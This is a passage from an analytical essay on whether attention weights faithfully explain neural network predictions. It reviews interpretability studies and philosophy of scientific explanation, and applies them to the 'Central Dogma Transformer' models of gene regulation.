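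First, they fixed all the weights at the same value and retrained the networks. On two news tasks, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell by less than 0.01. They dropped both tasks, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

Second, they trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention weights vary without deliberate alteration. The weights were similar across networks on short film reviews, but varied a great deal on discharge summaries of patients without diabetes. The altered weights that Jain and Wallace found on those summaries were therefore less remarkable. This weakens the original experiment, but it also counts against reading those weights as explanations, since retraining the same network would give different ones.

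Third, they took the attention weights from a trained recurrent network and froze them inside a simple network that processes each word separately. The simple network performed better with these weights than with equal weights or weights it learned for itself.

For the fourth test, they trained a new network to imitate the original's predictions while moving its weights away from the original's. For each text, training minimised

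difference in prediction − λ × difference in weights

where λ sets how strongly to push the weights apart. This answers their own objection, because a single set of trained parameters now has to produce the altered weights for every text. It worked on all four remaining tasks. Predictions moved by 0.014 to 0.036 on average, while the weights moved by 0.41 to 0.51 on a scale that ends at 0.69. But the weights could not move nearly as far for the same change in prediction as in Jain and Wallace's search. When Wiegreffe and Pinter froze adversarial weights of this kind inside the simple network, it did much worse on three of the four tasks.

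| F1 score | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent network, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, weights from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
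| Simple network, adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention may offer a plausible explanation, but that their adversarial networks are a reason for caution if someone wants the one faithful explanation. The fourth test confirms a weaker version of Jain and Wallace's claim, since two networks of the same design can make nearly the same predictions with quite different attention weights.

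The third test is the strongest evidence in attention's favour, but it is mostly evidence about the data. If a second network benefits from the weights, they must mark words that are informative about diabetes or about a film. The first network may still have used other words for its own predictions. CDT-II's list of genes for *GFI1B* can likewise be useful without showing how the model predicts.

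### Whether overwriting the weights is an intervention

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, argue that attention cannot provide causal explanations of a network's behaviour. They use Woodward's account, on which a causal explanation requires knowing what would happen under surgical interventions, which change one variable while the other relevant variables stay the same. Attention is one layer in a large system and depends on everything the earlier layers compute. Grimsley and colleagues argue that neither Jain and Wallace nor Serrano and Smith controlled this larger system, and that nobody can. They recommend looking for non-causal explanations, such as mathematical ones.

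This seems too strong. On Woodward's definition, an intervention on the attention weights must affect the prediction only through those weights. When Jain and Wallace overwrote them, the vectors from the earlier layers and every trained parameter stayed the same, so any change in the prediction had to come through the weights. CRISPRi never gets this close to the ideal. Overwriting the weights cuts them off from the queries and keys that normally determine them, as an intervention is meant to do. Setting a barometer's needle with a random number generator likewise cuts it off from the air pressure.

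Grimsley and colleagues also hold that a system resists surgical intervention if one variable affects another only through intermediate steps, because freezing those steps would block the effect. But researchers need to freeze them only to find out whether the first variable acts directly. Woodward's definition allows an effect to pass through any number of steps, provided that it starts at the variable someone set. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) treats a network's entire computation as its causal graph, and researchers who have the model can access every step in that graph.

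The objection has some force for single weights, although an experimenter can intervene cleanly on a gene's whole row of weights. Because the weights sum to 1, setting A's weight to zero has a side effect. Either the other weights grow, or the total falls below 1 and the later layers receive a kind of input that never occurred in training. Serrano and Smith rescaled the weights to avoid the second problem, so their result combines the effect of removing one item with the effect of increasing the weight on all the others.

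In their first test, Wiegreffe and Pinter froze the attention weights at equal values before training, and the rest of the network learned parameters to suit them. This compares two networks, so it shows whether the task needs attention, but not what the weights did in the original network. Overwriting the weights of a trained network does test this, and in the recurrent classifiers the effect was often small.

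### Why not measure importance directly?

By 2020 there were several ways to measure how much each input matters to a prediction. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why anyone with that goal would use attention. Besides gradient attribution, there are occlusion methods, which delete an input and record what changes, and propagation methods, which pass the output back through the layers and divide it among the inputs. Most of these methods follow the whole path from input to prediction, while attention weights describe one point on that path, after other layers have mixed the inputs. Attention weights take slightly less computation to obtain, but a gradient needs only one line of code and one backward pass. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers check attention against gradients when they could use the gradients themselves.

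They admit that these methods have flaws. Deleting a word produces a text unlike those in the training data, so the prediction may change for that reason alone. A list of scores for single inputs can't fully explain a network in which inputs interact. They still consider attention's role within a network a good research topic, as long as nobody confuses that role with the importance of the inputs.

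Ota partly follows Bastings and Filippova's advice, since he recommends gradients for choosing candidates to test. His comparison in CDT-I also supports them. Weights and gradients mostly picked out different DNA positions, though the two lists shared about five times as many as random lists would. But he hopes to use the attention map to read the DNA-to-RNA step by itself, whereas a gradient shows that a position affects a gene's predicted expression but not which layer the influence passed through. Bastings and Filippova accept such questions about a layer's role, though the weights alone may not answer this one.

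### Later tests on transformers

The 2019 experiments mainly used recurrent networks with one attention layer, often on tasks that hardly needed attention. Bastings and Filippova cite work by Vashishth and colleagues showing that random weights barely affect text classification, while equal weights substantially damage machine translation. Attention might therefore explain more where the network depends on it, and research on transformers gives this idea some support.

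Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, studied cross-attention, which Ota uses to connect genes to DNA. In their transformers, it connects the words being written out to stretches of a recording. To measure how much each stretch mattered, the researchers masked random parts of the sound 20,000 times and recorded how the predicted words changed. Cross-attention averaged over all heads and layers had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.63 with this measure. Individual heads had weaker correlations. In the smallest model, the best head reached 0.52 and some were close to zero, while the average over the last layer's heads reached 0.59.

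The team also masked the vectors that enter the cross-attention layers, after earlier layers have mixed the sound. The correlations rose to between 0.52 and 0.75, so mixing accounts for part of the mismatch, but a good deal remains even at the layer's own inputs. Papi and colleagues interpret a correlation of 0.5 as capturing about half of what matters. That is generous, because the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, roughly a quarter to two fifths for the original sound.

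Ignoring the values is another source of error. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, multiply each weight by the length of its value vector relative to the output, and by the cosine of the angle between the two:

contribution = weight × (length of value / length of output) × cos(angle)

The contributions sum to 1, and a negative one means the token pushes against the layer's output. In the first worked example, this measure gives B most of the credit, although A has the largest weight. Cunningham and Cirone removed tokens from four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, following the order given by each measure. Raw attention weights were the worst guide to which tokens mattered. Including the length of the values improved the results, and including both length and direction worked best.

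*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in LLaMA and other common large language models, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads, although it carries very little information. Softmax makes each head's weights sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to draw on still has to put the weight somewhere. Cunningham and Cirone find that the values of these tokens oppose those of other tokens and damp the layer's output. The tokens are therefore causally important, but an attention map, which seems to show where the model found its information, doesn't reveal this role.

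In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of function words and punctuation in small language models before the softmax step. This raised attention to those tokens by 16% to 24%, but the models didn't get better overall at using earlier context. The test is weaker than those percentages suggest, because in one model the average weight rose only from 0.0112 to 0.0139. They also confirmed the rise only at a distance of five tokens, but measured its effects on behaviour at distances of 40 to 90.

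Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) report the best recent result in favor of attention in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. They wanted to predict how much a language model's answer would change if they removed parts of its input. Averaging the attention weights over all heads worked badly for some models, so they learned a coefficient for each head from 2,000 examples, with 32 random removals each. On new examples, the weighted combination of heads predicted the effects of removal better than gradients did, and about as well as methods that perform many removals for every example. Coefficients learned on general examples also worked on specific tasks.

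Attention weights in these models therefore contain real information about what drives the output. But finding the heads that hold it took 64,000 runs with parts of the input removed, and an uncalibrated map doesn't show which heads they are. Reviews take a similar view. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes attention alone as insufficient and lists two methods as standard for transformers. One propagates relevance back through all the layers. The other multiplies the attention maps of successive layers, which accounts for mixing but still leaves out the values. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) notes that attention weights nevertheless remain a common debugging tool. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) presents the weakness of raw weights as a reason to switch heads off and observe the result.

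### Which objections apply to a model with biological labels

The objection that the task doesn't need attention is stronger for some models than for others. CDT-I's cross-attention weights were nearly uniform, so on Wiegreffe and Pinter's reasoning they can't explain much. CDT-II's are not, and one could test whether they matter by retraining the model with the weights fixed at equal values and comparing its accuracy with the original's. A large drop would show that the model needs them, while a small one would suggest that it predicts mainly from each gene's own expression.

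Jain and Wallace's altered weights are also a weaker objection here, at least in their original form. In the yes-or-no tasks, they had to preserve only one number per text, whereas altered weights in CDT-II would have to preserve 2,361 predictions at once. Some genes may even resemble the diabetic patients, if the model relies on one dominant enhancer and nothing else in the DNA can replace it. But the non-uniqueness that Brunner and colleagues proved doesn't depend on how many predictions a model makes. It arises within a head from the number of positions and the length of the value vectors, regardless of whether the positions represent DNA and the queries represent genes.

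The problem of mixing applies fully to CDT. The 2019 studies traced much of the trouble to recurrent layers that spread information across the text, and self-attention in CDT does the same across the DNA. This is a problem for Ota's defence of the CTCF result, which relies on CDT-II's own layers having transformed the DNA vectors considerably. The more those layers mix the positions, the less one can infer about the DNA at a position from a large weight on it. If they mix the positions very little, the weights are easier to tie to particular places on the DNA, but the marks from Enformer probably survive.

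The labels narrow what a weight could mean. Heads in a language model have no assigned role, so a large weight could reflect grammar, meaning or a place to put unused attention. In CDT's cross-attention layer, a weight can only connect a gene to a DNA position, and only in one direction. But each gene's weights must still add up to the same total, even if nothing in the DNA affects its prediction. Finding out which weights matter would take something like Cohen-Wang and colleagues' calibration, which here would mean removing stretches of DNA from the model's input, recording how each gene's prediction changes, and learning which heads' weights predict those changes. Such heads would be a faithful guide to the model, and biologists could then compare their weights with what happens when CRISPRi silences the same stretches in a cell.

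## Whether accurate prediction can supply explanation

Even if this calibration showed biologists which stretches of DNA drive each of CDT-II's predictions, they would still need a reason to believe that the cell depends on the same stretches. Ota's main reason is CDT-II's accuracy, which he calls "evidence that the learned mechanism is faithful", meaning true of the cell. Yet he does not accept even high accuracy as such evidence for a task-oriented model. Whether this is reasonable depends on how prediction relates to explanation, which philosophers of science discussed long before neural networks existed.

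### The mapping requirement

*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) gives a standard example about a flagpole and its shadow. The flagpole's height equals the shadow's length times the tangent of the sun's elevation, so when the sun is at 45 degrees, a 12-metre shadow perfectly predicts a 12-metre flagpole. But the shadow doesn't explain why the flagpole is that tall, even though the flagpole's height explains the shadow's length. The same equation works in both directions, so something other than the equation must make one of them an explanation.

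In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) propose that a model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto those of the mechanism that produces it. The model's variables must correspond to the mechanism's components, activities or organisation, and the dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations. A model that fails this requirement only redescribes the phenomenon, however precisely.

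The usual test case is the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for how a nerve cell's membrane lets sodium and potassium through when the cell fires. *How do Computational Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?* (Brun, Konsman and Polger, 2024) recounts Craver's view that these equations are a summary of data. He holds that nobody had explained the nerve impulse until researchers discovered ion channels, the membrane proteins that open and close, and could match them to the equations' variables.

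Some philosophers find the requirement too strict. A formula for how cells in the visual cortex respond to patterns of light can answer questions about what would happen under other conditions, even though nothing in it corresponds to a part of the brain. Brun and colleagues add that, read literally, the requirement would make every idealised model inferior to a more detailed one. Craver and Kaplan themselves reject that reading.

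Even the strict version of the requirement doesn't favour mechanism-oriented models as such, because it applies to the finished model and not to its designer's intentions. A network built only to predict could meet it, and biological labels don't guarantee that a network will. Cao (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argues that certain neural networks are good examples of mechanistic models, given the right notion of mapping. CDT-II meets the part about variables fairly easily, since it has a vector for every gene and one for every stretch of about 130 bases. The part about dependencies is harder to meet, because a large weight between a gene and a stretch of DNA would have to correspond to an effect of that DNA on that gene, and labelling the vectors doesn't ensure that it does.

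### Different mechanisms that fit the same data

Good predictions can't establish such a correspondence if a different mechanism would predict equally well. Philosophers call this situation underdetermination, and two variables are enough to produce it. Let X and Y be the expression levels of two genes, rescaled so that each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), with a correlation of 0.8. One possibility is that X causes Y:

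Y = 0.8X + 0.6E

Here E is standard normal noise, independent of X. The variance of Y is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, as required. Another possibility is that Y causes X:

X = 0.8Y + 0.6E′

where E′ is standard normal noise independent of Y. A third is that some unmeasured Z causes both. All three can produce exactly the same joint distribution of X and Y, and in all three X predicts 64% of the variance in Y.

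| Mechanism | Mean of Y among cells where X happens to be 2 | Mean of Y after someone sets X to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Y causes X | 1.6 | 0 |
| Z causes both | 1.6 | 0 |

Data from a million more undisturbed cells would not help anyone choose between the rows. But researchers could find out whether X affects Y by setting X to 2 in 100 cells. The average of Y would be close to 1.6 if it does and close to 0 if it does not, with a standard error of at most 0.1.

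McCormick (2026), in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, points out that researchers rarely observe the causes they care about. They observe proxies, such as a patient's symptoms or a plant's visible traits, and many combinations of hidden causes and measurement processes can produce the same proxies. McCormick calls a question about mechanism identified if its answer is the same under every mechanism compatible with the data and the stated assumptions.

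If two mechanisms produce the same distribution of data but imply different answers to a question, no method that uses only the data can reliably answer it. Such a method gives each answer with the same probability whichever mechanism is real. The probabilities of the two answers can't add up to more than 1, so the method is wrong at least half the time under at least one of the mechanisms. This is true for a dataset of any size.

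McCormick illustrates this with a simulation of Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas. Crossing hybrid plants that have round yellow seeds gives round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green offspring in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel's explanation is that a plant carries two hereditary factors for each trait and passes on one of them. But two weighted coins, one for shape and one for colour, would give the same ratio if each landed on the more common trait three times in four. For a cross between a hybrid and a wrinkled green plant, however, Mendel's account predicts a quarter of each type, while the coins would still give 9:3:3:1.

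McCormick trained 60 small neural networks on simulated offspring of the hybrid cross alone and then tested them on the second cross. Networks with almost the same accuracy made noticeably different predictions, and on average they predicted that nearly half the offspring would be round yellow. Another 60 networks also received labelled data from other crosses, including the second. The most accurate of these predicted shares of 0.24 to 0.26 on average. The comparison supports McCormick's advice to collect data for which the rival mechanisms predict different results before building a more complex model, although networks should be expected to do better on a cross they have trained on.

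The disagreement is easier to miss when there are many variables. In a further simulation, 22 models of three types learned to predict an outcome from 20 variables, two of which were closely correlated. All 22 had similarly small errors on new data. When McCormick changed one of the two correlated variables while holding the other fixed, the models' predictions diverged widely. Genes whose activity rises and falls together pose the same problem for a model of a cell.

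McCormick doesn't object to complex models in general. He counts AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, as a success because it answers a narrow question, draws on geometry and evolutionary records, and passed blind tests against structures that experimenters had withheld. He also accepts that a finding can be useful without identifying a mechanism. One objection is that the simplest compatible mechanism will usually be the right one. McCormick answers that researchers who rely on simplicity should state it as an assumption, along with a test that could refute it. CDT's layout is also an assumption that researchers should state and test. It rules out any influence of genes on DNA, but leaves open about 2.1 million possible links between the 2,361 genes and the 896 positions in each window.

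CDT has an advantage over the cases that worry McCormick most because it learns from CRISPRi screens. Predicting the results of interventions is a much harder test than predicting how undisturbed cells behave, and it comes closer to what Woodward requires of a causal explanation. This is probably the best argument for treating accuracy as evidence of mechanism.

However, the evidence covers only what the experiments changed. Suppose silencing a stretch of DNA lowers the expression of genes B and C. The DNA might regulate B, which in turn regulates C, or it might regulate each separately. Both accounts can predict the same average changes, and their predictions differ only when someone silences B. The screen behind CDT-II directly targeted 28 of the model's 2,361 genes. For most pairs of genes, it includes no cell in which CRISPRi targeted either gene.

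### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Underdetermination shows that an accurate model could have the wrong mechanism, but not how often this happens. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studies planetary orbits, for which the right mechanism is known. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions without knowing why they moved that way. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force between the sun and the planet, proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

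The researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance. Under Newton's laws, the future of an orbit depends only on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A model that generalised from the state should therefore treat orbits in similar states alike when it learns a new task. To test this, the team retrained the model on 100 small artificial datasets whose correct answers were a simple function of the state. It often gave different answers for orbits in very similar states and similar answers for orbits in very different states.

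The team also retrained the model to predict the force itself. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, it predicted the others poorly. After retraining it on 10,000 simulated systems, they used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit the forces it predicted. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance between the planet and the sun. When the team gave a model the true state as its input, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

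Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies on piecemeal rules that differ from task to task. They found something similar in the board game Othello. Models that nearly always proposed legal moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly. But the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one, so the models had kept as much of the board as their training task required.

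These tests measure what a model does after retraining, so they show only indirectly how it originally predicted the orbits. It may not have needed forces, since continuing an ellipse is enough. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the vectors inside such models and traced part of the original failure to the input format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting vector, so at the start of training the vectors for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, the best linear readout of those vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86 (1 would be perfect). Liu and colleagues argue that this is too imprecise for working out distances, let alone forces.

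They trained new transformers on a simpler problem, a single planet orbiting a fixed sun, using continuous coordinates and some added noise. They also varied how many past positions the model could use. If the time step Δ is short, Newton's laws need only two:

r(t + Δ) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δ) + a(t)Δ²

where r is the planet's position and a its acceleration due to gravity.

| Past positions available | Readout of the force (R²) | Readout of the ellipse (R²) | Error when predicting far ahead |
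|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 | Larger |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 | Smaller |

The transformer encoded the force almost perfectly with two positions, but with 100 it encoded the shape of the ellipse instead. It also predicted better with 100, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise in any one of them. A readout shows that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. Still, the change from force to ellipse suggests that the models were solving the problem differently.

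The experiment supports one of Ota's claims and undermines another. A simple restriction on the design changed which quantities the network encoded, as he would expect of a mechanism-oriented model. But accuracy did not indicate which model encoded the force, since the model that fits ellipses had the lower prediction error.

### Evidence that links a model to the world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan agrees that accuracy alone doesn't explain anything. She argues that the obstacle to explanation is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the opacity of neural networks.

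She starts with a simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two kinds of coin occupy a grid, and a coin moves whenever fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, though no coin required a majority of its own kind. The model shows how segregation could arise from mild preferences. It explains segregation in a real city only if there is evidence that such preferences drive people's moves there, and researchers gathered some only many years later. Knowing how a computer runs the simulation, or following each coin around the board, would add nothing to the explanation.

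Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, and its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of tests carries little information. Sullivan infers that the network tracks doctors' decisions as well as the development of disease. It suggests hypotheses but doesn't yet explain why patients fall ill.

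The remaining network guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures of each person, it could tell which of two men was gay with 91% accuracy, and which of two women with 83%. Its developers presented this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both faces and orientation. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with such hormones, and its link to the supposed cause was very weak despite its high accuracy. Because the three networks are equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that the difference in what people can learn from them must come from the evidence outside the model.

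If she is right, biologists could learn about gene regulation from an opaque model, provided that independent experiments confirmed the patterns it relies on. A model layout that mirrors the cell would not replace those experiments. Ota, by contrast, wants to find the mechanism by reading the model.

But Sullivan's argument requires more access to the model than the word "opaque" suggests. She accepts that researchers need to know roughly which features a network uses, and recommends methods that highlight the important parts of an image, for example to catch a network that tells wolves from dogs by the snow behind them. Medical knowledge about moles supports the cancer network only if the network uses the mole and not something else in the photograph. Researchers therefore still need an explanation that is faithful to the model, at least in outline, and the previous section's doubts about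 attention weights apply to any outline that relies on them. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan adds that when mistakes would have worse consequences, researchers need both stronger outside evidence and more transparency.

Her comparison with Schelling is also open to question. His model includes a possible cause from the start, so researchers knew what to look for in real cities, whereas someone has to extract a candidate cause from a trained network before anyone can test it. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) instead treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe a phenomenon without giving its causes. On that view, evidence about the world can confirm that a network's pattern is real without explaining why it occurs.

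### Biology inside models built only to predict

Whether task-oriented models can supply candidates is partly an empirical question, and researchers have found recognisable biology in some of these models. Posner and colleagues review work on ESM-2, a network trained to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. Its layers were not designed to mirror how proteins fold or bind. Researchers studied it with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's internal vectors as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some of the features corresponded to binding sites, where a protein attaches to other molecules, and others to recurring structural motifs.

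CDT-I itself provides an example for DNA. One enhancer in its data affects the gene *FNDC5*, 726,000 bases away. Ota used gradients to find the DNA position that mattered most to the prediction, which was a CTCF binding site 56,700 bases from the enhancer. Separate measurements of DNA folding in K562 cells showed that the enhancer and the gene touch, and a loop anchored at that site could explain the contact. As with CDT-II's CTCF result, Enformer probably supplied the information about the site, and Ota grants that he hasn't separated its contribution from CDT's own. Enformer fits his definition of a task-oriented model, so his most detailed example probably depends on biological features inside a kind of network that he argues can't give insight into mechanism.

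Results for models of single cells are less encouraging. Posner and colleagues cite a study of two such models, scGPT and Geneformer, which found that their attention patterns reflected which genes vary together, not which genes regulate others. They take the mixed record to mean that interpretability research tells us about the model rather than the world, and that training itself has to encourage a network to organise its knowledge around mechanisms. Ota would agree, but the findings on ESM-2 suggest that ordinary training sometimes partly achieves this without such encouragement.

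The mapping requirement applies to both a model's variables and its dependencies. The protein results are good evidence that the variables in a task-oriented model can match the domain, but much weaker evidence that its dependencies do. A feature that becomes active at binding sites corresponds to a component of a mechanism, but it doesn't show that the network represents what binding does, or what would change if the site were missing.

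### What follows from the lack of a guarantee

Ota is right that a task-oriented model's internal representations have no necessary relationship to causes in the domain. But they may still be related, and people may still be able to learn about mechanism from such a model. The CDT-II paper says more carefully that internal representations "often do not correspond directly" to biological entities or relationships. This claim is about frequency and is compatible with what researchers found in ESM-2.

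Models with a mirrored layout have no such guarantee either, because training rewards only their outputs too. CDT-I's DNA-to-RNA layer was in the right place, but its weights hardly differed from one gene to another (correlations above 0.99), so it had learned almost nothing about which DNA regulates which gene. An early version of CDT-II, trained on 9,335 genes, also had nearly uniform attention. Its attention map gained structure after Ota kept only the 2,361 genes that two separate experiments had detected. He suspects that the other genes had added noise. If so, whether the layout produced a readable map depended on the choice of genes.

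Ota acknowledges this in the CDT-I paper, writing that whether the structure captures biological causes requires "experimental validation rather than architectural assumption". He could still argue that a mirrored layout makes a match more likely without guaranteeing one. The orbit models show that this can happen. A transformer given only two past positions can hardly predict the orbit without computing something equivalent to the acceleration. CDT-II is less constrained, since it could predict much of the change from each gene's own expression. A layout raises the chance of a match more when it leaves fewer such alternatives open.

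## Whether the model's layout and weights match the causes in the cell

Ota took CDT's layout from the central dogma, so whether it matches the causes in a cell depends first on what the central dogma describes. Crick published the idea in 1958 and set out to correct misunderstandings of it in *Central Dogma of Molecular Biology* (1970). The dogma concerns only the transfer of sequence, in which the order of units in one molecule determines, unit by unit, the order in another. The dogma is that sequence information can't pass from a protein to DNA, RNA or another protein. *60 years ago, Francis Crick changed the logic of biology* quotes notes from 1956 in which Crick wrote that once information has got into a protein "it can't get out again". The popular version, that information flows from DNA to RNA to protein, comes from textbooks, according to *Generalizing the central dogma as a cross-hierarchical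 principle of biology*.

Crick also points out that the dogma doesn't cover the rate of these processes. Gene regulation is largely about that rate, and proteins help to set it. *A logic-based dynamic modeling approach* credits Jacob and Monod with showing this in 1965. The lactose repressor in *E. coli*, for example, blocks transcription without changing the DNA's sequence, so it is consistent with the central dogma.

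A diagram of what causes a gene's activity needs an arrow from protein back to DNA, which a diagram of how sequence passes between molecules does not have. Ota's first premise is about causes, because he wants to read the maps as regulation, so the central dogma supports only part of the layout that the premise requires.

### The missing route from proteins back to DNA

Ota knows about this feedback and leaves it out so that each weight has a single interpretation. A better reason to leave it out for the DNA vectors is that they come from a reference sequence, which transcription factors don't alter, so an arrow from proteins to sequence would make little sense. Proteins change which parts of the sequence are active. CDT-II has a partial substitute for this effect, because each gene's query depends on the measured expression of other genes, including those that encode transcription factors.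 The model can therefore use different DNA positions for the same gene in different cells.

The transcription factor *GFI1B* shows how much is still missing. It has hundreds of known targets, many far from its own gene. *JUN* is one target that CDT-II predicted correctly.

| Step in the cell | Counterpart in CDT-II |
|---|---|
| CRISPRi silences the start of *GFI1B* | DNA vectors for the region, computed from the intact sequence |
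| *GFI1B* RNA falls | *GFI1B*'s measured expression |
| The cell makes less GFI1B protein | None |
| Less GFI1B protein acts on the DNA that controls *JUN* | None |
| *JUN* RNA changes | *JUN*'s measured expression (input) and its predicted change (output) |

No part of the model represents the two steps by which GFI1B protein would act on *JUN*. The model has to connect the genes directly, either in the RNA self-attention layer or after pooling. The 6.6-fold enrichment for *GFI1B*, the best-known result from CDT-II, comes from that self-attention layer. A model with no DNA input could have the same layer, so the result is little evidence for the order DNA, RNA, protein.

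This map also has the ambiguity that Ota kept out of the DNA layer. Ota labels some of *GFI1B*'s partners in the map as genes that *GFI1B* regulates, some as genes that regulate it and some as both. An earlier version of the paper interprets the two-way links as feedback loops. The model leaves out a protein-to-DNA layer, but its data still contain feedback. The effects of that feedback can end up in the gene-to-gene weights, where they can be interpreted in more than one way.

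*Central Dogma Transformer III* (CDT-III; Ota, 2026) doesn't fill the gap either, because it uses 189 proteins from the cell surface, and GFI1B, which works on DNA in the nucleus, isn't among them. The protein-to-DNA layer that Ota suggests for the future would also need measurements of transcription factors.

### Most genes' own DNA is outside the window

The DNA-to-RNA layer in CDT-II has 2,361 rows, for genes from across the genome, but its columns cover only about 57,000 bases on either side of the silenced site. If these genes were spread evenly over the roughly 3.1 billion bases of the human genome, there would be one every 1.3 million bases, and a window of 115,000 bases would include one about one time in eleven. Real genes cluster, so some windows will hold several, but for any window, nearly all rows belong to genes whose promoters are outside it.

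When the silenced gene is *GFI1B*, *JUN*'s weights must still sum to 1, so the layer spreads them all over the DNA around *GFI1B*. A large weight there could mark an indirect cause, because a position that controls *GFI1B* affects *JUN* through GFI1B protein, and Woodward's definition allows such intermediate steps. But every gene that responds to *GFI1B* would then depend on the same few positions, so a correct map would have hundreds of nearly identical rows, and none would show which DNA directly regulates that row's gene.

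This is a problem for one of Ota's interpretations. He found 165 genes, many involved in processing RNA, that draw on similar DNA positions, and he suggests that they share transcriptional regulators. But the shared positions are near the silenced sites, and with few exceptions these positions can't be the promoters or nearby enhancers of the 165 genes themselves.

The comparison with ENCODE's maps of regulatory DNA is also less specific than it looks. Ota plots averaged attention profiles for the five held-out genes, but three of those genes (*CD44*, *TFRC* and *TNFSF9*) aren't among the 2,361 that the model represents, so they have no rows of their own. The profile around *TFRC* must therefore come from other genes' rows. Its peaks can show that the model favours regulatory-looking DNA near *TFRC*, which is a real finding, but they can't show which gene that DNA regulates.

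CDT-II could also use a window without reading individual positions. The training cells share only about 440 windows, one per silenced site, so the model could treat each window as a label for its site. That label would help little with a held-out gene, whose window is new, so the model would have to rely more on the cell's measured expression.

In CDT-I, Ota centred the windows on enhancers rather than on the target genes' promoters because he worried that the model would otherwise learn to predict from the distance between the two. This is a sensible precaution for a test of accuracy, but it means the map often can't contain the gene's end of the link it is meant to show. To fix this, he proposes a second window around the gene's start.

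### Routes around the layers

CDT can make predictions for a gene without going through that gene's own row, even when the gene's regulatory DNA is in the window. Each version of CDT has at least one path that bypasses a layer Ota wants to interpret.

| Model | Layer | Bypass |
|---|---|---|
| CDT-I | DNA to RNA | The model pools the DNA vectors directly |
| CDT-I | RNA to protein | The model pools the RNA vectors directly |
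| CDT-II | DNA to RNA | The model pools the DNA vectors directly |
| CDT-III | RNA to protein | The pooled output of the first stage goes straight into the protein prediction |

CDT-III also has CDT-II's bypass because it reuses that model as its first stage. So the statement that DNA information reaches protein only through RNA is true of CDT-I's protein vectors, but not of its predictions.

Pooling causes a second difficulty. CDT-II condenses all the gene vectors into one, fuses it with the pooled DNA vector into 512 numbers, and predicts all 2,361 changes from those. Nothing ties *JUN*'s row to *JUN*'s prediction. The DNA information in that row may affect the prediction for *CD52* as much as the prediction for *JUN*. In the cell, an enhancer that acts on *JUN* changes *JUN*'s transcription first and affects other genes only as a consequence.

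The bypasses also affect gradients, which Ota describes as "reverse Central Dogma tracing" because they run backwards from the prediction through protein and RNA to DNA. For CDT-I, he writes the gradient as a single product along that route. With three routes, the chain rule gives a sum of three terms. Write D for the vector at one DNA position, R for the RNA vectors after the DNA-to-RNA layer, P for the protein vectors after the RNA-to-protein layer, and ŷ for the predicted effect:

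dŷ/dD = ∂ŷ/∂D + (∂ŷ/∂R)(∂R/∂D) + (∂ŷ/∂P)(∂P/∂R)(∂R/∂D)

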